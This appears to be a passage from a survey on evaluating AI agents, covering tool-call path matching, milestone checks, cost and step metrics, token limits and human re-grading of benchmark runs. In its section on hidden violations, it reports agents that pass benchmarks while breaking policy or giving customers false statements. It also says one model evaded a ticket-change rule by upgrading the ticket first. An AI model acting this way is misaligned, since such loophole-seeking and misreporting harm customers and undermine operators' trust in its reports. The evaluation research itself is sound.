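- Execution success is the share of all calls that return a valid result without an error.

They tested 20 models on 104 tasks. The last column of this selection shows how well the agent fulfilled the task, as scored from 0 to 1 by a model judge, o4-mini.

| Model | Name validity | Schema compliance | Execution success | Task fulfilment |
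|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.1% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 0.261 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 98.3% | 92.8% | 0.394 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.7% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 0.636 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 0.677 |

GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b made valid calls at almost the same rate, but the judge rated their results very differently. The three rates only cover calls the agent made, so an agent that makes one valid call and gives up scores 100% on all three. The rates are useful for finding faults in how a model uses its tools, but a high rate is weak evidence that the model can do the job.

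### Comparing a whole path

A path check compares all of an agent's calls with a reference path. `agentevals`, a package from the software company LangChain, has four modes:

- Strict matching requires the same calls in the same order.
- Unordered matching requires the same calls in any order.
- Superset matching requires every reference call and allows extra ones.
- Subset matching allows only calls that are in the reference, but doesn't require all of them.

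By default, two calls match only if their arguments are equal, though developers can relax this rule. An in-order check, which falls between strict and superset matching, requires the agent to make the reference calls in the reference order but allows other calls between them.

For example, an airline agent that has to move a customer's flight should look up the booking, the fare rules, the available flights and the customer's payment method, and then change the booking. If the customer has supplied enough detail, the agent can do the four lookups in any order, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid orders. A strict match to one reference path accepts only one of them, so an agent that does the lookups in a random order and then changes the booking correctly fails 23 times out of 24.

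Unordered matching accepts all 120 possible orders of the five calls, but only 24 are valid. In the other 96, the agent changes the booking before it has finished its lookups, and in 24 of those it makes the change before looking anything up. The final state may still be correct if the fare rules happened to allow the change.

Agents may also use different tools. One agent might call a tool named `get_trip_summary` that returns both the booking and the payment method. Another might write one script that does all four lookups and then makes the change, in which case the record may contain a single call to `run_script`.

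| Run | Valid? | Strict | In-order | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lookups in another order, then the change | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reference path plus a look at the seat map | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `get_trip_summary` replaces two lookups | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
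| One script does everything in a valid order | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The change, then all four lookups | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The change with no lookups | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

No mode scores every row correctly. Only subset matching passes the agent that looked nothing up. LangChain recommends subset matching for detecting unnecessary calls, which it does well, but it needs to be combined with a check that the agent did the work.

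A scorer can calculate precision and recall over calls instead of giving a pass or fail. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference calls that the agent made. (These differ from the precision and recall of a check, which count whole runs.) The agent that uses `get_trip_summary` makes four calls, three of which are in the five-call reference, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The agent with the script scores 0% on both. The agent that changes the booking first scores 100% on both, although it is the only one of the three that does the task incorrectly.

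### Milestones and forbidden events

A better check for the flight task would enforce only the part of the order that matters. Four rules, each requiring one lookup to come before the change, accept all 24 valid orders and reject the other 96. They also allow the agent to look at the seat map.

More generally, a task author can list milestones, which are events that must happen, and forbidden events, which fail the run. Some milestones may have to come before others. For the flight task, the milestones could be that the agent has seen the fare rules and that the booking has the new date. A forbidden event could be a charge to a card the customer didn't choose. If the author describes events by what happened rather than by tool name, the agent can use the trip summary or the script and still pass.

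A sample grader for refunds in Anthropic's guide requires three milestones: calls to `verify_identity`, `process_refund` with an amount of no more than $100, and `send_confirmation`. The sample doesn't specify an order, so unless the software adds one, an agent could pay the refund before verifying the customer and still pass.

### Encoding every valid path

Michelakis and colleagues go further and encode all the valid paths for a task as a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that are each labelled with a tool call and its arguments. A scorer follows the agent's run through the automaton one call at a time. A call may lead to a new state or, if it is a harmless read or repeat, leave the state unchanged. If the current state has no arrow for a call, the scorer records the call as harmful and stays in the same state, so the agent can still recover.

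In the flight example, the automaton has to track which lookups the agent has done. That takes 16 states, one for each combination of completed lookups, plus a final state for the changed booking. With ten independent lookups, only 1,025 states would cover more than 3.6 million valid orders.

The framework, also called CORE, has five metrics. Most first remove harmless calls that didn't change the automaton's state. Suppose the only valid path without detours is A, B, C, and the agent makes the calls A, B, X, C, where X is harmful.

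- Path correctness measures how close the agent's path is to the nearest reference path. Let L be the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The score is 1 − 2L / (the two lengths added together + L), which here is 1 − 2/(4 + 3 + 1) = 0.75.
- The order composite averages path correctness with a score for whether the matching calls are in the right order (Kendall's tau, rescaled to run from 0 to 1). A, B and C are in order, so the result is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.
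- The harmful-call rate is the share of the remaining calls that are harmful, here 1 in 4.
- Prefix criticality penalises early harm more than late harm. If each position counts half as much as the one before it, this run scores 0.87. Had the agent made the harmful call first, it would have scored 0.47.
- Efficiency compares the total number of calls with the length of a valid path, here 3/4.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight mostly small models in 14 simulated settings, including a farm robot, a bank and a smart home. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% on the Berkeley leaderboard's response-based check, close to o4-mini's 79.8%, but it averaged 4.1 harmful calls per run compared with 1.4 for o4-mini, and its path correctness was 0.46 compared with 0.81. In the legal compliance setting, the models reached the correct final state in every run, but their path correctness averaged only 0.41. In one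 task there, an agent was told to check whether a rule was in the terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced the rule without checking and still reached the correct final state.

These results show that a state check can miss skipped steps, but the leaderboard's existing methods catch some of them. In the same legal setting, the leaderboard's response-based check passed only 43.6% of runs. CORE counts a call as "harmful" if the automaton has no arrow for it, so a safe call that the author didn't anticipate would count as harmful too.

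A variant of path correctness softens this by also comparing the run with repaired versions of itself, in which the scorer deletes each harmful call or replaces it with a permitted read. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.46 to 0.65, which suggests that the score depends heavily on which references the scorer allows.

Someone also has to write the automata. Michelakis and colleagues supplied one for every prompt and verified each by hand. With about ten tasks per setting, that came to roughly 140 automata. If a developer adds a tool like `get_trip_summary`, someone has to revisit the automaton for every task in which an agent might use it. This work is easier to justify for a few fixed procedures that a company tests every day than for hundreds of varied tasks.

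### Should the path count towards the score?

Anthropic's engineers prefer to grade the result, and in their guide they call checks for a set order of tool calls "too rigid". The flight example supports them, since two of its five valid runs fail every kind of path matching. The guide's refund sample does require an identity check, but the engineers say the sample is meant to illustrate many types of grader, and it doesn't prescribe a sequence, which is what they object to. They also recommend partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. To award that credit, a scorer needs some information about the path.

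Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) take a similar middle position in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend small tests of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it runs the test suite before declaring a coding task finished. When a score on a large benchmark drops, these tests can show which behaviour changed. The engineers advise a strict check for a particular step in simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a rigid sequence and prefer to check the outcome, for instance with a model judge.

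One of their examples asks an agent for the weather in Mountain View and passes it only if it called the web search tool. A tool-call check is sensible here because a stored answer would go out of date, and an agent that answers without looking it up is guessing, even if it is right. The test would still need updating if the agent gained a dedicated weather tool.

Scoring an agent's path is most justified when its steps can cause harm that the final state doesn't show. Michelakis and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers money to the wrong account and then reverses the payment. The final balance is correct, but if the connection had failed between the two calls, the money would have stayed in the wrong account. LangChain justifies strict matching with a similar example, in which an agent should look up a policy before authorising an action.

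### Successes that hide violations

Yao and colleagues conceded that an agent could pass τ-bench while breaking the shop's policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged every transcript with the policy and the expected actions in front of it. A run counted as a clean success only if it passed τ-bench and met six conditions:

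- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It had really done what it said it had done.
- It reported data such as prices and dates correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Retail, τ-bench | Retail, clean | Airline, τ-bench | Airline, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
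| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successes contained at least one violation. Mistral also fell from second to third in the ranking on the retail tasks. GPT-5's retail score drops from 58% to 24% if it has to succeed on all four attempts at a task.

GPT-5 was both one of the agents and the judge, so it may have been lenient with its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model, but this doesn't show how many violations it missed. The test is also strict, because one incorrect statement about the policy disqualifies a run, just as a forbidden refund does.

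On the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. False statements about the policy or the data made up 35%, 65% and 55%, respectively. A tool-call check can detect a forbidden cancellation, but not a false claim to a customer that a refundable ticket is non-refundable. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can leave the database correct and still serve the customer badly, but weaker evidence for matching tool calls, which would have caught only some of the problems.

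Cao and colleagues also found cases that support the opposing argument. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer, and in some of these cases the database check rejected an alternative that a written criterion accepted. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the run passed even though the agent never got to carry the action out.

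### A contract instead of a path

*GroundEval* scores the evidence an agent used but lets the agent gather it in any order. Each task has a contract that lists which places the agent must check, which records it may use and how recent they can be. Software drafts the contract by observing a run, and a reviewer corrects it. This should take less work than writing one from scratch, but the draft can only contain what happened in the observed run. If the agent never opened the complaints database during that run, for example, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing from the draft.

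The framework has three kinds of question, which concern cause and effect, what a particular employee could have known on a given date, and absence, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" to that last example must also have searched the places where the report would be. Each run gets an answer score and a path score. The framework combines them with weights and multiplies the result by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of access violations. For questions about absence, the path score has a weight of 70%.

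The test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 employees and outside contacts.

| Question type | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools | Path score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an employee could know | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Cause and effect | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
| Absence | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

In the main example in *GroundEval*, the agent said that a colleague had not created a web page. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two model judges given only the question and the agent's reply rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85, while *GroundEval* gave it an answer score of zero and a combined score of 0.19.

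This shows that a judge can mistake a fluent answer for a well-researched one. But the agent's answer was wrong, so comparing it with a stored answer would have caught the error without inspecting the path. The agent also answered poorly in the other two detailed examples. None of the three examples shows the case the framework was designed for, a correct answer based on evidence the agent wasn't allowed to use. Oddly, access to the company's records also lowered the answer score on two of the three question types. A score that low makes it hard to learn much about how often correct answers come from invalid paths.

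### Requiring steps and forbidding acts

Much of the disagreement comes from treating rules that require a path and rules that forbid an act as the same kind of rule. "Call `get_booking`, then `get_fare_rules`, then `change_booking`" sets out how the agent must do the task. "Never read another customer's records" only rules out one act, so the agent can do the task in any other way, with any choice or order of tools.

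The two kinds of rule also tend to fail in opposite ways when an agent does something the rule's author didn't foresee. A required path usually produces a false rejection, while a list of forbidden acts usually produces a false acceptance because the new behaviour isn't on the list. For example, if an airline forbids direct changes to cheap tickets, an agent can upgrade the ticket and then change it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. CORE's automata treat everything unlisted as harmful, which is safer for a robot arm than for a research assistant.

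Requiring an identity check before a refund combines both, since it forbids the refund until something else has happened. If the rule names `verify_identity`, it will reject an agent that used another approved method. The rule's author can avoid this by having the environment record whether the customer is verified, then checking that record when the refund happens. Cao and colleagues' framework allows this by treating login status as part of the environment's state, separate from the database. The same check would also work for an agent that does everything in one script, since it depends on when the refund happened, not on what the agent called.

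A developer can often build the rule into the refund tool, so that it blocks refunds to unverified customers. No agent can then break the rule through that tool, and a final-state check is enough to show whether the refund went through. But a tool can't always enforce rules about what an agent reads or says.

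## Step counts, tokens and cost as scores

Counting steps, tool calls, tokens, minutes or dollars is easier than checking an agent's path, because nobody has to decide what the path should have been. A program can add them up for any run without knowing whether the agent did the task. These process metrics are therefore simple to collect but easy to misread, and their definitions differ between benchmarks.

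### What goes into each count

The word "step" causes the most confusion. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a desktop, distinguishes model responses, batches and actions. Clicking a field, typing some text and pressing Enter counts as three actions, which make up one batch if the agent sends them in a single request and three batches if it sends them in three requests. *Async-RBench* (2026) counts each model response as one step regardless of how many tool calls it contains, so an agent can do more within a step limit by putting more calls in each response.

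Tokens divide into input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Agents read far more than they write, because the software usually sends the model the whole history of the run at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, a ten-step run sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 input tokens and a 20-step run sends 420,000, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input. Token counts are also hard to compare between companies' models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, a 2026 comparison of Claude and GPT models, warns that Anthropic and OpenAI split text into tokens differently, so the same prompt produces different counts.

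Aggarwal and colleagues measure elapsed time from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding the time needed to prepare the virtual machine and score the result. The measurement depends on how quickly the model's provider responds that day. Kapoor and Stroebl, who ran hundreds of machines in parallel, caution that rate limits may have distorted their timings.

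Dollar cost is the number of tokens multiplied by their prices, plus any other charges. Providers discount input they have recently processed and cached. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run with 3 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 30,000 output tokens costs $3.60. Without the discount it would cost $15.75. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) therefore distinguishes the actual bill, the bill without the caching discount, and the cost if every model had the same price per token. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses a common price, so that differences in cost reflect token use rather than model prices. A common price avoids results like those in *ReproBench*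 (2026), where two models cost $0 because their providers were offering them for free.

The counts can put the same agents in different orders. These are averages from Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on 50 OSWorld tasks, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets:

| Agent | Score | Batches | Actions | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 91.6% | 7.1 | 19.9 | 2,060 | 127 s | $0.71 |
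| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 16.6 | 20.0 | 1,564 | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 91.6% | 19.9 | 26.9 | 3,735 | 136 s | $0.66 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 11.7 | 53.6 | 10,435 | 444 s | $0.50 |

Kimi K3 used fewer batches than Gemini 3.8 Flash but more than twice as many actions. It wrote five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and took more than three times as long, but cost less.

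### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and accuracy by dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. Suppose agent A is cheap and unreliable, while agent B is more expensive and more reliable:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $1.20 |
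| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Expected cost per task if a person repairs each failure for $10 | $5.50 | $2.20 |

Agent A has a lower cost per success than agent B, but that measure leaves out the cost of repairing failures. A costs $0.50 per attempt and fails half the time, while B costs $1.20 and fails a tenth of the time. If each failure costs $10 to repair, the average total per attempt is $5.50 for A and $2.20 for B. B is cheaper overall whenever a repair costs more than $1.75. Cost per success therefore suits tasks where failures are harmless and easy to detect, such as a programming exercise with good tests. It's a poor guide to an agent that might send a refund to the wrong card.

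The independence assumption can also fail. Agent A might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the other half, no matter how many times it retries. Erol and colleagues calculate cost per success separately for each problem, so A's would be $0.50 on the first half and infinite on the second. They also allow a human expert as an alternative, which keeps the cost of getting a correct answer finite.

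Real differences can be much larger than in this example. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares agents that look for security vulnerabilities, running them on the same ten tasks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. The Cybench agent succeeded on five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but since the model was the same, the gap in cost must come largely from the software around it. The totals rightly include failed runs, because an average over successful runs alone would make an agent that spent most of its money on failures look cheap.

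### From accuracy to accuracy and cost

The demand for cost reporting goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. These agents used elaborate methods to debug or reflect on failed code. The paper compared them with simple baselines, including "warming", which calls the model up to five times until its code passes the example tests and makes its output more random with each call. They ran every agent five times.

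Warming was about as accurate as the best published agent. Of the three published agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Since retrying alone can raise accuracy, readers of a leaderboard that ignores cost may credit a new design with gains that anyone could get by paying for more retries. This is a problem even for researchers who don't care about cost. But HumanEval's problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the elaborate methods might help on harder ones.

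A year later, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied the recommendation on a large scale. Kapoor and Stroebl plotted accuracy against dollars and tokens, and marked the Pareto frontier, which contains the agents with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the dollar frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

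Results also depended on whether cost was measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the dollar frontier in only one. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen 80% since its release, which cut its cost per success by the same proportion without any change in its behaviour. The models in that study are now old, so its rankings are mainly of historical interest. Its token counts remain more useful than its dollar figures because readers can multiply them by current prices, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024.

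In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench. For a given model and task, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30. A cost measured on one run per task is therefore noisy, especially on a small benchmark.

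Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs on each task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and agents in the expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files again. This doesn't prove a spending cap would be harmless. A run may become expensive because it went wrong early, and stopping it sooner would save money but wouldn't make it succeed.

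Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At low effort, it wrote fewer tokens per task than at medium effort (1,598 vs. 4,125), but it needed more model responses (56.0 vs. 32.5) and more time (492 vs. 268 seconds). It also scored lower (33.6% vs. 57.6%). With little reasoning, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

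### Comparing an agent's steps with a person's

An agent's step count means little without knowing how many steps the task needs. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) supplies a reference path for every OSWorld task. Two computer science graduate students wrote the shortest paths they could find, checked each other's work, and carried out the actions to confirm that each path passed. One version of each path counts every action separately. Another groups actions that a person could perform from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc averaged 13.2 single actions or 4.5 groups.

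Abhyankar and colleagues then calculated a Weighted Efficiency Score for 16 agents from their published runs. For each successful task, they divide the reference number of steps by the agent's number. Failed tasks count as zero. They average these values over all tasks and multiply the result by a penalty for spending many steps on failures:

penalty = 1 − (average steps on failed tasks / the agent's step limit)

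The agent with the highest success rate, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of tasks but had an efficiency score of 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. But those figures are the success rate divided by each efficiency score, so they also include the penalty for failures. For example, an agent might succeed on 40% of tasks, always in exactly the reference number of steps, and spend an average of 32 steps on its failures with a limit of 50. Its efficiency score would be 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4%. By the same division, it would appear to take 2.8 times as many steps as necessary, although its successful runs waste none.

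The penalty also depends on the step limit, which the agent's developers choose. If they raised the limit from 50 to 100 and the agent still gave up after 32 steps, the multiplier would increase from 0.36 to 0.68. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own limit, since an agent with a higher limit may take more steps. But this makes scores hard to compare between agents with different limits.

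The reference paths mostly exclude scripts, because the study takes an ordinary user as its standard. An agent that replaced twelve clicks with one script would get an efficiency of 12, or 1,200%, on that task. CORE's efficiency metric depends just as heavily on its reference path. Steps also differ in how long they take. On one task, Agent S2 took 50 steps and another agent, GTA1, took 54, but GTA1 needed almost twice as long because it generated several plans at each step and chose one.

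### When a short run is misleading

An agent that gives up early costs little to run. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on circuit design, reports that Llama 4 Maverick met none of its eight objectives at near-zero cost, so it would look like the most efficient model on a chart of cost alone. Dividing success by tokens removes this extreme case but still favours agents that stop too soon. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports such a ratio for three agents that use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent with 85% accuracy and 1.25 million tokens gets 0.68, while two agents with 100% accuracy get 0.48 and 0.38. Whether the saved tokens are worth a 15% failure rate depends on how serious a failure is, which the ratio doesn't measure.

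An agent may also use extra steps to check its work. In three benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, since an agent that is already doing well has more to verify. Still, training an agent to minimise its steps could easily remove the checks along with the wasted effort.

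Average step counts can also mislead when agents solve different tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that its model solved tasks in an average of 24.9 steps, compared with 29.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the tasks that both solved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6. Most of the gap came from tasks that only Claude solved, which took it more steps on average.

### Step and token limits

Most benchmarks stop an agent after a set number of steps or tokens, or a set amount of time. Without a limit, an agent stuck in a loop could run forever, but a limit also means that an agent that would have succeeded later is marked as failing. The score therefore depends partly on the limit, which often isn't reported beside it. The 16 agents in OSWorld-Human had limits of 15, 50 or 100 steps.

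*SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents in 3D scenes, scores the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the lowest limit to the highest, and the agents' ranking changed. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, raising the limit from five to ten tool calls improved success, but raising it to 15 added little. Plotting scores at several limits shows where raising the limit stops improving them. But when researchers make the plot by cutting long runs short, it may understate what an agent could do if it knew it had only ten steps and planned accordingly.

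McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied token limits for the UK AI Security Institute. They gave six models far larger budgets than usual and recorded when each run first reached its best score. The gains are averages across models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
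| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The agents could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Scores on the coding benchmarks rose less, partly because their usual budgets were already large. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so keeping last year's budget limit may hide progress in newer models, even if it was high enough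 for older ones.

Reaching a limit doesn't mean that an agent was close to finishing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model often ran out of tokens on Cybench, a set of security tasks, but a much larger budget barely improved its results. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a limit had stopped 59 of one model's 71 unsuccessful attempts, but most of the apparent effect of changing the limits was ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the original setting twice, the score was 27 out of 30 both times, up from 21.

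Benchmark authors can help by reporting how many failed runs ended at a limit. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports that 8.6% of its failed runs did, so its budget explains few of the failures. Agents can also use different amounts of resources under the same limits. *Async-RBench* sets the same limits for every agent but still records what each one used, including the tokens used in failed runs.

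### Cost figures inherit the errors of the check

Cost per success depends on a count of successes, which usually comes from an answer, state or path check. If the check rejects a correct run, the run's cost still counts but its success does not. In the earlier example of agents A and B, if the check accepts 75% of true successes and 10% of failures, as in the formula for observed scores, A's true success rate of 50% is observed as 42.5%, and B's 90% as 68.5%.

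| | True figure | Figure from the faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| A, cost per success | $1.00 | $1.18 |
| B, cost per success | $1.33 | $1.75 |
| A, expected cost with $10 repairs | $5.50 | $6.25 |
| B, expected cost with $10 repairs | $2.20 | $4.35 |

The check's errors raise the expected cost more for the more reliable agent, because that agent has more successes to wrongly reject. Its expected cost nearly doubles, since the calculation includes a $10 repair for each rejected success, even though the work was already correct.

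False acceptances can distort cost per success even more. If an agent gives up immediately, costs one cent per attempt and never succeeds, its true cost per success is infinite. But if the check wrongly accepts 10% of its attempts, its measured cost per success is ten cents, and it looks like the best value of the three.

The same problem affects studies of wasted tokens. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. The excess was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. They suggest that the models can't detect when a task is too hard for them. But the benchmark's tests decided which tasks counted as failures, so some of the extra tokens may have gone to correct repairs that the tests rejected.

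### Efficiency inside the score

Some benchmarks build efficiency into the score itself. The best case for doing so comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games that agents must work out without instructions. Its designers want to measure how efficiently an agent learns, and an agent that eventually wins by trying everything hasn't shown much of that. Every agent also has the same set of moves, so no one can replace twelve actions with a script. The formula, which *VISTA* (2026) sets out as the official scorer applies it, gives each completed level a score of

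min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

The human figure is roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the official test stops an agent after five times the human count, when it could earn at most 4%. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. This scoring approach comes from a robot navigation measure that multiplies success by path efficiency.

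Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, level one counts for 1/15 of the score and level five for 5/15. An agent that completes every level in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches human efficiency on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Ranking the second agent higher is defensible in a test of learning efficiency, but someone who needed the whole game finished would choose the first.

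Most practical tasks are closer to the second case, and combining the numbers can produce rankings that few users would want. In OSWorld-Human's results, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 10.9% of tasks and InfantAgent completed 35.0%, but the GPT-4o agent ranked slightly higher on the combined efficiency score with single actions, at 8.5% to InfantAgent's 8.4%.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that how to measure cost depends on who will use the measurement. Researchers comparing models want measurements that stay the same over time, so they should avoid measuring cost in dollars, while a company choosing an agent wants to know exactly what it will pay. Both groups can use a report that lists success and cost separately, gives the number of input, cached and output tokens, and dates the prices. The company can then add its own cost of failure, which no benchmark author can know.

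When a task has a real deadline or spending cap, a limit is better than a weighted score. If a customer will wait only two minutes for a reply, an agent that takes three has failed, however good its answer. An agent that could reply in 30 seconds needs no bonus for finishing early, and can use the remaining time to check its work.

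## Studies in which people re-graded the same runs

The most direct way to measure a check's errors is to save a set of runs, ask experts which ones completed the task, and compare their verdicts with the official scores. Both grades apply to the same runs, so any difference comes from the grading rather than from a change in the agent's behavior. The comparison gives both precision and recall if the experts read every run, but it can't reveal false acceptances if they read only the runs that the official check failed. In either case, the comparison treats the experts' verdicts as correct, although experts also make mistakes.

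### Rules that miss almost half of the successes

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind for web agents. It covers 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (its image-based counterpart), AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web), and WorkArena and WorkArena++ (office tasks in business software). The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Six researchers who work on web agents judged whether each run succeeded, based on its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. A second person re-labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

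The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. For every 100 runs that the experts called successful, the rules accepted 56, plus about 11 that the experts called failures. The two errors partly cancel, but the official count is still about 67 successes instead of 100.

Many of the false rejections are correct answers worded differently from the reference. The question in one WebArena task is "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" An agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park. The run failed because the task uses `exact_match` with the reference "Acadia National Park".

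The table gives success rates on the three benchmarks for which the study reports them. The last column uses GPT-4o as a model judge.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Experts | Rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
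| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |
| WorkArena++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 9.2% | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The rules understated every agent's success, but by very different amounts. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL's official score was 89% of its score from the experts, while Claude's was 56%. These uneven errors also changed how two agents ranked. The experts scored GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks, but under the rules, Qwen2.5-VL led on WebArena and WorkArena++ and tied with GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. Each benchmark supplied at most 100 tasks, so the official gap of 3.9 points on WebArena amounts to no more than four tasks. The gaps between the two agents in the experts' scores are larger, from 4.6 to 14.2 points.

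### How reliable are the human labels?

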